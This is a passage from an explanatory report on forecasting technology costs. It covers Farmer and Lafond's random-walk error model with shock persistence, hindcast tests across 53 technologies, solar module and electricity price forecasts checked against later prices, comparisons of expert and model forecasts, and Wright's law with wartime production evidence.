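| Milk, 10 years | 0.11 | 1.12 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Transistors (K = 0.24), 1 year | 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Transistors, 10 years | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1 |

For a given m, the rescaled errors should all follow the same Student t curve, whatever the technology, its improvement rate or the horizon. A researcher can therefore fix m, pool thousands of errors from dozens of short records, and compare their distribution with that curve.

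Unlike the error model of Nagy and colleagues, this curve is derived from the random walk without being fitted to forecast errors, so the data can contradict it. If improvement rates changed often, for example, errors at long horizons would be larger than the curve predicts. Under the formula, errors grow in proportion to K, which explains why they grow faster for some technologies than for others.

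*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) puts forecast errors from another rule, Wright's law, on a common scale with those from Moore's law and compares both sets with the same variance formula and Student curve.

### Shock persistence

So far each shock has arrived in full within one year. Farmer and Lafond found signs that costs which rise more than expected in one year tend to do so again in the next, and they extended the random walk to allow for it:

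y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t, with standard deviation σ, and θ is the shock persistence, the share of last year's shock that arrives again this year. With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of cost by 0.10 in one year raises it by another 0.063 the next year, and the total increase of 0.163 is permanent. With θ = 0, the equation is the plain random walk.

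Some persistence arises because many of the yearly costs are averages over the year. If a price jumps on 1 July and stays at the new level, that year's average includes half of the jump and the next year's average includes the rest, so a single jump appears as two rises in a row. A short algebraic demonstration from San José State University shows that successive changes in the averages share part of the same shock, so they are positively correlated even when the shocks are uncorrelated.

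Farmer and Lafond cite a 1960 result by Holbrook Working on this effect. If a price follows a random walk from day to day, successive changes in its yearly average have a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. Farmer and Lafond use a θ of 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45, so averaging alone is not enough to explain their value.

The new variance comes from writing the forecast error as a sum of separate shocks and working out how much each contributes. Farmer and Lafond keep the same forecast, which extends the latest cost at the average rate, because it is simpler and more robust.

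| Shock | Number of such shocks | Effect on the error per unit of shock |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the estimation window | 1 | −τθ/m |
| Window, except the latest year | m − 1 | −τ(1 + θ)/m |
| Latest year | 1 | θ − τ/m |
| Future, except the target year | τ − 1 | 1 + θ |
| Target year | 1 | 1 |

Shocks in the window matter because they distort the estimated rate. A future shock has its full effect of 1 + θ unless it arrives in the target year, when there is no time left for the remainder. The latest known shock does two things: it distorts the rate, and its remainder will arrive next year without the forecast allowing for it. Squaring each effect, multiplying by the number of shocks and adding up gives

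A* = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

and the variance of the error is σ²A*. Since yearly changes now contain two shocks, their variance is K² = (1 + θ²)σ², so in terms of volatility

variance of the error = K² × A*/(1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier K²(τ + τ²/m). Persistence hardly affects a one-year forecast made from a long record, because K already measures the whole yearly change, including what carries over from the year before. At long horizons, persistence makes the errors larger because shocks that push the same way two years running cancel out less. With θ = 0.63 and a long record, the standard deviation of the error ends up about 1.4 times as large as when θ is zero.

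The Student t result also becomes approximate, because it required K̂ to be independent of the forecast error, and that no longer holds exactly. K̂ also tends to be too low, because neighbouring changes resemble each other and so vary less within a short window than they do over the long run. With m = 5 and θ = 0.63, the estimated variance is about 18% too low on average. Farmer and Lafond checked the approximation by simulation and found it excellent for windows of more than 30 changes but noticeably off for small ones.

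Unlike μ and K, θ has the same value for every technology. Farmer and Lafond say it would be surprising if all technologies really shared one value, but the records are too short to estimate θ reliably for each. Even with their full records of 14 yearly values, the chemicals phenol and acrylonitrile have estimates of −1.00 and +1.00, which Farmer and Lafond take as a sign that the estimation failed. Estimates from only five changes are worse. A shared value will be somewhat wrong for each technology, but it adds much less random error than 53 unreliable estimates. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the errors of their hindcasts.

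### The price of solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond apply the formula to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The record from 1980 has 34 yearly prices and so 33 changes, with an improvement rate of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The volatility is fairly high partly because prices strayed a long way from the trend in the early 2000s. For 2030, τ = 17, and with θ = 0.63 the calculation runs as follows:

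- τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.76
- 1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ² = 1 + 1.222 + 0.397 = 2.619
- A* = 2.619 × 25.76 − 1.26 = 66.2
- A*/(1 + θ²) = 66.2/1.397 = 47.4
- standard deviation = 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03

Shocks after 2013 account for about two-thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the older shocks, almost entirely through the estimated rate.

The central forecast is a fall of 17 × 0.10 = 1.7 in the logarithm, which takes the price from $0.82 to $0.15. For the 2030 price to be no lower than in 2013, the forecast would have to be too low by at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond use the normal distribution when m is as large as 33, and it puts the probability of such a miss at about 5%. The Student t would put it slightly higher. The 95% range is $0.02 to $1.13, and the 50% range is about $0.07 to $0.30.

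The $0.15 is a median, so the actual price is equally likely to be above or below it. The average of all possible outcomes is higher, about $0.25, because a price four times the median is 45 cents above it, while a price one quarter of the median is only 11 cents below it. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because, unlike the average, it doesn't depend on the estimate of K. The average also grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

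The table repeats the calculation with and without persistence, and with an estimation window of five changes instead of 33. All four rows use the same μ and K and the normal distribution.

| m | θ | Standard deviation of the logarithm | 95% range for 2030 | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.63 | 1.03 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |
| 33 | 0 | 0.76 | $0.03 to $0.67 | 1.3% |
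| 5 | 0.63 | 1.70 | $0.005 to $4.16 | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.30 | $0.01 to $1.90 | 10% |

Leaving out persistence cuts the chance of no improvement to about a quarter. The short window raises it by more, because 17 years is more than three times the window's length, so most of the variance comes from the estimated rate. With so few changes, the forecaster should also use the Student t distribution. For m = 5 and θ = 0.63, that raises the chance of no improvement from 16% to 19% and widens the 95% range to between a tenth of a cent and about $17. A price of $17 would undo most of the progress since 1980. Someone with only six years of data on a technology this volatile can say very little about its price 17 years later.

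The same distribution gives the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose cost has no trend. In the central forecasts, solar matches the rival's cost after 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's cost is as volatile as solar's, with independent shocks and the same window and θ, the variances of the two forecast errors add, and solar has about a 66% chance of being cheaper in 2030.

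Solar has so far run ahead of the central forecast. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that the global average price of a module has fallen by 75% since 2017. The forecast rate would have cut it by a little under 60% in nine years. A lead of that size is well within the range, but one technology can't show whether the range has the right width. Farmer and Lafond needed thousands of hindcasts to test that, and they set m at 5 to get so many from such short records. The formula with persistence is only rough at that value, so they also simulated the errors that the model should produce.

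## How well the predicted errors matched the real ones

Farmer and Lafond ran their test on the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they started from every past year with at least five yearly changes behind it, estimated the improvement rate and volatility from the latest five changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. A typical record of 16 yearly costs has ten such starting years. The first allows ten forecasts, the next nine, and so on down to one, for a total of 55.

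The 53 records gave 8,212 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond excluded those reaching more than 20 years ahead, which left 6,391. A 16-year record would give only 15 hindcasts with a window of ten changes instead of five.

The number of hindcasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length, so a few long records supply most of them. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212. The 20-year limit cuts its share from a third to a fifth, but milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules still supply 55% of the hindcasts between them. These counts follow from the lengths of the records:

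| Forecast horizon | Technologies with a hindcast | Hindcasts | Share from milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 684 | 11% |
| 5 years | 48 | 477 | 14% |
| 10 years | 26 | 278 | 23% |
| 15 years | 14 | 175 | 34% |
| 20 years | 9 | 121 | 45% |

### Simulated copies of the dataset

Comparing the real errors directly with the formula would not work well, both because the formula is rough for a window of five and because the hindcasts overlap. A ten-year forecast from 1960 and another from 1961 share nine of their ten years, so a price jump in 1965 makes both less accurate. All 6,391 hindcasts come from just 949 yearly changes in cost. An ordinary significance test would treat the hindcasts as thousands of independent observations and would reject almost any model over a trivial discrepancy.

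Farmer and Lafond therefore generated an artificial cost record for each technology, as long as the real one, using a random walk with that technology's improvement rate and volatility and a chosen value of θ, the shock persistence. They made the same hindcasts on the artificial records as on the real ones and calculated the average squared error at each horizon. They repeated the whole process thousands of times with new random shocks.

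The model generated these copies, so the spread of results among them shows how far chance alone can push the errors from their expected size. The copies have the same overlaps as the real data and the same series lengths, such as 79 years for milk. If the real errors fall well outside the spread, either the model or the value of θ is wrong.

### The growth of the errors

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and at long horizons their curve ran nearly parallel to the predicted one. Farmer and Lafond found no strong support for the idea that errors grow faster than they would under a random walk, though they had thought this quite likely because technologies change so much over time.

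The plain random walk, which has no persistence (θ = 0), predicted squared errors about half as large as those observed, a gap far outside the spread of the simulated copies. A typical miss was therefore about 1.4 times as large as this model implies. If the shape of the distribution is otherwise right, a 95% range built with the model from five changes would miss about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

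### Choosing θ

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways. First, they estimated it separately from each technology's full record and averaged the results. They dropped eight of the 53 estimates as failures because the values were almost exactly 1 or −1. Of the remaining 45 estimates, 35 were positive. The plain average was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the average weighted by the number of hindcasts was 0.25.

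The second way to estimate θ was to find the value that best reproduced the real errors. For each candidate value, they simulated 3,000 copies of the dataset, divided the real average squared error by the simulated one at each of the 20 horizons, and averaged the 20 ratios. The average was closest to 1 at θ = 0.63.

With that value, the predicted errors matched the real ones very well at horizons of three years or more. At one and two years, the real errors were visibly larger than predicted but still inside the band that held 95% of the copies, though only just at one year. With θ = 0.25, the real errors were slightly outside the band at horizons of one to six years and slightly inside it after that.

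Farmer and Lafond also tested whether the full distribution of errors, not just the average squared error, matched the prediction. They rescaled each error by its horizon and volatility, pooled the results, and used three measures of the distance between the pooled distribution and the predicted Student t curve. They then compared each distance with those from 10,000 simulated copies of the data. The p-value is the share of copies that were further from the curve than the real data.

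| Measure of distance | p-value, θ = 0.25 | p-value, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute gaps | 0.1% | 21% |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 0.2% | 16% |
| Largest gap | 1.1% | 20% |

If θ were 0.25, a mismatch between predicted and real errors as large as the one observed would occur in at most about 1% of datasets. If θ were 0.63, it would occur in about 20%, which is no reason to doubt the model. A θ of zero fit worse than 0.25.

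### What 0.63 measures

The direct estimates of the share of one year's shock that recurs in the next average about 0.25, roughly what yearly averaging of prices would produce on its own. They don't support reading 0.63 as a finding about technology.

Farmer and Lafond also tried using θ to improve the forecasts, by adding the part of the latest shock that had yet to arrive. The best value of θ was 0.26 for forecasts one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. A carry-over from last year should be easiest to see one year ahead, and the best value there agrees with the direct estimates. Even at that horizon, accuracy improved by only a few per cent.

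So actual persistence from one year to the next is probably nearer 0.25, and the higher figure makes up for other things that enlarge long-range errors. Lasting changes in a technology's improvement rate are an obvious candidate. Farmer and Lafond did not model these changes explicitly, but they note that the hindcast errors include their effect. They also say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

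A forecaster can set the width of a forecast without knowing why θ is 0.63, because that value gives a multiplier that makes the ranges wide enough. The choice of θ also matters fairly little when the record is long. In the forecast of the 2030 solar price, using θ = 0.25 instead would reduce the standard deviation of the logarithm from 1.03 to 0.91. But a multiplier of unknown cause is harder to apply to a new field. If it mostly reflects how often improvement rates changed among mid-century chemicals, there is no particular reason to expect it to be right for a technology whose rate changes more or less often.

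### Longer windows and slower progress

A forecaster should use a technology's whole record if its improvement rate and volatility never change, but a shorter window may do better if they drift, because old data is then misleading. Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes and found that errors fell steadily as the window lengthened, roughly as the model predicts for constant parameters. Only 20 of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a window of 16. Farmer and Lafond also tested windows of up to 35 changes, and the pattern held, though only five technologies have records long enough for a window of 35.

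Part of that improvement comes from better estimates of volatility, not better forecasts. The errors are normalised by dividing them by estimated volatility, and a window of four changes often gives an estimate that is far too small, which inflates them. Under the formula, lengthening the window from 4 to 16 halves the squared error of a ten-year forecast, and the better volatility estimate reduces the normalised squared error by a further factor of about 2.6.

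At long horizons, actual costs also tended to be higher than forecast, so progress was slightly slower than the past rate implied. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be chance. Beyond that there was evidence of a real bias, but it came from fewer and fewer technologies, and a third of the 15-year hindcasts were for milk.

### Weaknesses of the test

The most obvious objection is that Farmer and Lafond judged the fit on the same errors they used to choose θ. They reply that θ is a single number estimated from more than 6,000 forecasts, and that a good match at 20 horizons at once "was far from guaranteed", since there might have been no θ below 1 that produced large enough errors.

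This is a fair reply about the growth of the errors. Raising θ lifts the whole curve by a similar proportion at most horizons and hardly changes its shape, so the shape is a real prediction that the data could have contradicted. The match in overall size is not a prediction, because Farmer and Lafond picked θ to match the average squared error. The p-values of around 20% fall between these two cases. θ was not fitted to the full distribution of errors, but that distribution is related to the average squared error, so the test makes 0.63 look slightly better than it should. A cleaner test would have chosen θ on half of the technologies and judged it on the other half.

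The 6,000 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, partly because they overlap. In addition, when a technology progresses steadily for five years, its estimated volatility is tiny, so its normalised errors are enormous, and squaring enlarges them further. A few such periods can therefore substantially change the average squared error, and θ with it. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the average squared error has a finite expected value but an infinite sampling variance. The simulated copies contain the same steady periods, so the significance tests allow for them, but the θ estimate of 0.63 is still imprecise.

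Farmer and Lafond simulated each technology separately, so their simulated copies of the dataset don't allow for shocks that hit many technologies at once. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals. If chemical prices rose and fell together, the real dataset holds fewer independent cases than each copy, and the band of plausible results should be wider. That would make θ = 0.25 harder to reject and the acceptance of 0.63 less informative.

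Farmer and Lafond checked whether the long records drove the results. They gave each technology the same weight, however many hindcasts it had, and report that this did not change the results qualitatively. They also drew 26 of the 53 technologies at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the errors kept the same pattern of growth. Milk is missing from about half of those draws, so milk alone can't explain the pattern.

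Another of their checks is much weaker. They lifted the 20-year limit, included hindcasts up to 73 years ahead, and found little change. But 1,431 of the 1,821 hindcasts this added are for milk, as are all of those more than 34 years ahead.

Weighting can't solve the shortage of long records either. Only nine technologies have hindcasts at 20 years, and three of them (geothermal electricity, concentrating solar power and polystyrene) have just one each, so the evidence at that horizon comes mostly from the other six. There is good evidence that the formula gives ranges of about the right width for horizons up to about ten years, where the data cover at least 26 technologies.

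Even at short horizons, the test shows only whether the ranges are right on average across technologies. The 95% ranges can contain 95% of outcomes across the pool while being too wide for half of the technologies and too narrow for the rest. Most of the technologies have only one or two dozen yearly costs, which is too few to check each technology separately.

### The price of solar modules in 2024

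Hindcasts are also limited because the researchers who design them already know how things turned out. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast, by contrast, was made before the outcome was known. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, the formula with θ = 0.63 gives a median of $0.27 for 2024, in 2013 dollars. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.77, which makes the 50% range $0.16 to $0.46 and the 95% range $0.06 to $1.24.

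The closest thing to an official outcome is Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026), which uses Farmer and Lafond's own figures for 2004 to 2009 and International Renewable Energy Agency prices after that. The series was updated in September 2026 but ends in 2024. Volewica's blog post *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026) uses this series and puts the 2024 price at 0.2% of the 1975 price, which was about $115 per watt in 2021 dollars. That is $0.23 per watt, or about $0.20 in 2013 dollars. Because 0.2% is rounded, the true value in 2013 dollars could be between $0.15 and $0.25.

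A second calculation gives a similar 2024 price. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* lists a 2019 price of $0.38, or $0.34 in 2013 dollars. According to Volewica, the 2024 price was 70% of the 2020 price. The 2024 price was therefore $0.24 if prices did not change between 2019 and 2020, and lower if they fell.

Open-market prices were much lower than this for a time. They fell 50% in 2023 alone, according to pv magazine USA's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). During a supply glut, they averaged 11 cents per watt worldwide and 31 cents in the United States, where tariffs keep out the cheapest Chinese modules, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar Panel Prices Are Low Again. Here’s Who’s Winning and Losing*. The table treats both averages as 2024 prices.

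| Measure of the price | In 2013 dollars per watt | Distance below the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data series, 2024 | about $0.20 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| United States average in the glut | $0.23 | 0.2 standard deviations |
| World average in the glut | $0.08 | 1.5 standard deviations |

All three are inside the 95% range and below the median. On the first measure, prices fell by about 12% a year, a little faster than the 10% that Farmer and Lafond assumed.

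Even a range half as wide would easily have contained $0.20, though, so the glut price of $0.08 is a slightly better test of the width. With θ = 0, the 95% range would have been $0.09 to $0.84, which just excludes it. But manufacturers struggle to survive at that price, so it partly reflects a temporary shock, some of which may have reversed by the next yearly average. The data sources also differ, since the series uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards, while Farmer and Lafond took their prices from market research firms.

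Solar's range was wide to begin with. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) rises with the yearly rate of improvement, and the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 times that rate accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this. They wonder whether investors face a trade-off between risk and return, or whether fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Solar's volatility was 0.15, compared with the roughly 0.10 that the line gives for its rate of improvement, so its price was harder to forecast than that rate would suggest.

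### The cost of solar electricity in 2020

The Nagy team also forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The actual cost is harder to determine than the price of a module because it depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs, and there is no single world price for a home system.

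A rough figure for 2020 can still be calculated from the International Energy Agency's estimate, quoted by Farmer and Lafond, of 17.7 cents per kilowatt-hour as a global value for 2013. Solar costs fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). That rate is consistent with the title of the World Economic Forum's *The price of solar power has fallen by over 80% since 2010* (2021). Seven years at that rate brings 17.7 cents down to 5.7. If the 2013 value describes large solar plants, the figure for home systems would be about 8.5 cents, because Nagy and colleagues estimated that electricity from industrial-scale systems typically costs two-thirds as much as electricity from home systems.

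Either value is well inside the range, because the forecast was too low by a factor of at most about 1.4 and its expected error was a factor of two.

In 2009 solar costs were above their long-run trend because materials had become more expensive, a rise that industry experts expected to pass. The forecast started from the trend line, so it began with a sharp drop in the first year. Starting from the latest cost, as Farmer and Lafond do, would have made the forecast higher in every year. The shock seems to have faded, at least in part, and the older method of starting from the trend line had an advantage in this case.

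### Experts and models against the costs of 2019

Two forecasts for one technology are limited evidence. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test on six energy technologies for which they had both observed costs and expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of future costs. They compared the experts' ranges with forecasts from four model-based methods, some of which predict cost from time, as Moore's law does, and others from the amount of the technology installed. They generated the model forecasts as if they had been made in various past years, then compared both the expert and model forecasts with the costs observed in 2019.

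The test used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though some models did better than others. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. None of the forecasts reached more than ten years ahead.

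Part of the reason is that experts tend to give narrow ranges. They may know a great deal about why costs will fall and still misjudge how wrong their forecasts could be. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, which covered ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond also found that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity were narrow compared with their own forecast for modules.

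In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases. They compared few technologies, and some of the experts' ranges did include the outcome. The comparison also favours models because it can only include technologies with a record of costs. For a new technology without one, experts may be the only source. It may help to ask them about something other than price. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, then derived cost forecasts from the ratings. When they checked the method on concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, its ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

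For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts of 2019 costs from both models and experts were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces.

Five out of six is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks. Even if every median were correct, at least five of six independent technologies would come in below it about 11% of the time. These technologies aren't independent, because the same subsidies and climate policies affected all of them, and that makes a lopsided result even more likely. The errors also run in the opposite direction from those in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, where progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

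Expert forecasts have erred in both directions too. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Battery forecasts were too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. A forecaster correcting for the usual expert bias would have raised cost estimates for nuclear power in 1975 and lowered them for renewables in 2015. Correcting for past bias had mostly failed with the American energy outlooks too.

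The misses do show that forecasts for technologies in the same sector can be wrong together. This doesn't change the formula for a single technology, which already includes that technology's past shocks. But it matters a great deal for a forecast that combines several technologies, such as the cost of a whole energy system. The total is easier to forecast than its parts when the errors are independent, because some of them cancel out, but this doesn't happen when they all come from the same policy.

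The large economic models that inform climate policy did much worse than either method. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. The modelers present these figures as projections rather than forecasts, and their models set minimum costs for solar that real prices have repeatedly fallen below. Extending the past rate of about 10% a year would have been more accurate than any of these projections, though still too cautious.

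Way and colleagues also tested a method closely related to Farmer and Lafond's on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They forecast costs from regularly spaced past dates and put a 95% range around each forecast. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the ranges. For electrolysers, which have a short and volatile record, the forecasts were less accurate and the ranges correspondingly wide. Like the Nagy team's test of Wright's law, these tests used actual later production, which a real forecaster would not have known.

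## Forecasting from production or from S-curves

The Moore's-law formula uses only past costs and dates. Forecasters often also know how many units have been produced or how much of the market a technology has reached. A model that uses this information might account for some of the cost changes that the random walk treats as chance. Its forecast ranges could then be narrower and still contain the outcome as often as they should.

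### Wright's law in yearly changes

Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, is the obvious candidate. François Lafond, Doyne Farmer and five colleagues worked out its forecast errors in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They wrote the law in yearly changes:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω × [x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

Here y is the logarithm of unit cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and η(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The exponent ω measures how strongly cost responds to production. For solar modules it is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23% (2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77). The shocks are permanent, as in the random walk with drift, unlike the noise around the lines that Nagy and colleagues fitted.

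The team used 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Most records start long after the first unit was made, so the team estimated earlier production. They assumed it had always grown at the average rate in the record, which makes the earlier total equal to the first recorded year's production divided by that rate. If a record starts at 1,000 units a year and production grows by 10% a year, the estimated earlier total is 10,000 units. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, so its estimated earlier total is about 125 times the first recorded year's production.

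They then made hindcasts in the same way as Farmer and Lafond, from five yearly changes at a time, but supplied each one with the production that actually followed. The variance of the error is

σ² × [τ + (total future growth in x)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth in x)]

The τ comes from future shocks, as before. The fraction comes from the error in the estimate of ω, which adds more to the forecast error the more production grows over the forecast period.

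### Why Wright's law and Moore's law agree

If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, Wright's law becomes a random walk with drift, with an improvement rate of μ = ωr. The fraction in the error formula becomes (τr)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, so the variance is σ²(τ + τ²/m), the same as for Moore's law. Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when there is no noise. For solar modules, ω is −0.38 and r is 0.318, which gives an improvement rate of −0.121, the same as the rate measured directly from costs.

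Cumulative production often grows steadily even when yearly production is erratic, because a bad year only reduces that year's addition to a much larger total. By the team's approximation, if yearly production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 2%.

Wright's law would be more useful if production grew erratically, because it is easier to see how cost responds to production when growth varies a lot from year to year. Suppose cumulative production grew by 10% in each of the past five years, and a forecaster expects the same growth for the next ten. The fraction in the error formula is 1/0.05, or 20. If past growth had instead been 0%, 20%, 0%, 20% and 10%, with the same average, the fraction would be 1/0.09, or about 11, and the forecast range would be 16% narrower.

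Few of the 51 products had such uneven records. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few hindcasts. In the estimates from full records, the yearly scatter around Wright's law is smaller than the scatter around Moore's law for only about a quarter of the products, and slightly larger for nearly half. For titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal whose production swung wildly, the scatter is 0.099 around Moore's law and 0.075 around Wright's. For hard disk drives, it is 0.314 around Moore's law and 0.364 around Wright's.

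For solar modules the scatter falls from 0.153 to 0.145, which would narrow the range by about 5% on a logarithmic scale. The choice of shock persistence matters more. The team used 0.19, the average of their direct estimates after removing nine extreme values. Matching the distribution of the hindcast errors suggested about 0.4, but that estimate changed with the estimation window and the longest horizon allowed. The team took this as a sign that the model was not quite right. Using 0.4 instead of 0.19 would widen a long-range forecast by about 11%. Adding production data therefore did not remove the gap that Farmer and Lafond had found between measured and fitted persistence.

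### Forecasting production as well

Even the small advantage of Wright's law depends on knowing future production. For solar modules, with a record of 40 yearly changes and a persistence of 0.19, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is about 0.60 under Wright's law and 0.63 under Moore's. An error of five percentage points in the yearly growth of cumulative production shifts the ten-year forecast by 0.38 × 10 × 0.05, or 0.19. If errors of that size are typical, they eliminate almost all of the advantage.

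Errors of five points are quite possible. The team's own solar forecast assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by 0.32 a year in logarithms, while most academic and industry forecasts at the time expected growth to slow. Forecasts of AI capabilities based on training compute have the same problem, because the compute also has to be forecast.

A forecaster also has to decide which production to count. A factory may learn mostly from its own output or from the whole world's, and a new design may benefit from all of the experience gained with an older one or from none of it. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, compares several reasonable choices and finds that they can lead to materially different cost projections even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production.

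The team concluded that Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate when production is likely to keep growing as it has. They recommended Wright's law when someone can choose the level of production, as a government does when it decides how much solar power to subsidise.

### Energy costs under three scenarios

Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to such a choice by comparing three scenarios for the world's energy system up to 2070. Fossil fuels largely disappear by around 2050 in the fast transition and by around 2070 in the slow one, and they continue to dominate in the third. For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, the study used Wright's law to calculate a distribution of future costs from each scenario's production. Oil, coal and gas prices have had no obvious trend for 140 years, so Way and colleagues modelled them as fluctuating around an average. They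 then simulated many possible cost paths and added up the cost of each scenario.

In the fast transition, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20. The total cost of that scenario is more uncertain than the cost of staying with fossil fuels, but its distribution is centred on a lower value. Way and colleagues put the chance that the fast transition is cheaper at about 80%, almost regardless of the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which planners mark down future costs. The expected saving is about $12 trillion at a rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%. Wide ranges can therefore support a decision if the distributions for the alternatives are far enough apart.

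The 80% compares two scenarios whose production is fixed in advance. Way and colleagues did not estimate how likely either scenario is, so the figure is not the probability that a fast transition will happen and save money. Fixing production also makes the expensive outcomes look worse than they would be, because people would buy more of something else if solar stayed costly. Way and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow this.

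The scenarios also include a period in which the two laws give different forecasts. In the fast transition, the growth of clean technologies eventually slows to 2% a year, in line with energy demand. With the exponent for solar modules, growth of 0.32 a year in cumulative production lowers cost by about 12% a year, but growth of 0.05 lowers it by only 2%. Under Moore's law, cost would keep falling at the earlier rate. Way and colleagues repeated the analysis with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions, with larger savings from the fast transition. It is still unclear which law is right after growth slows.

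### Does production cause costs to fall?

Using Wright's law to compare policies is also valid only if production causes costs to fall. But falling costs can raise production, because people buy more when prices are lower. Costs may also fall because of progress elsewhere that would have happened anyway, such as better materials from another industry. A regression with a time trend could in principle separate this outside progress from the effect of production, but that is difficult when production and time rise together, as they do in most records. The same problem made Nordhaus's law unreliable.

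The Second World War is an exception. Battlefield needs largely determined how many weapons the United States made, and production rose steeply and then fell. Ford built its first M-20 armoured cars in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September, then dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience or the passage of time mattered more than the current rate of production.

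*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses three sets of wartime records to estimate how cumulative production and time each affect cost. It regresses the change in the logarithm of cost on the change in cumulative production and a constant yearly trend.

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time alone |
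|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 monthly series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost at two dates, more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices for military departments | 7% | 54% |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress contributed in roughly similar proportions.

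The labour records give the most reliable estimate of the effect of production. In the contract data, the effect disappears if the model gives each department its own time trend, though the uncertainty is large. Different assumptions about production before the war often raise the share due to time, to as much as about 70%. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and may have inflated both estimates. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas a modern solar factory keeps changing its product.

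The results still suggest that costs fall partly with time, as in Moore's law, and partly with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. Suppose a product's cost is falling by 10% a year, half of it because of growing production, and cumulative production then stops growing. Moore's law predicts that the cost will keep falling by 10% a year, and Wright's law predicts that it will stop falling. The wartime split implies a fall of about 5% a year. Nordhaus's law could represent this split, but a forecaster with a short record would have to take the proportions from data like these, and the proportions vary a great deal between products.

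### The shape of adoption

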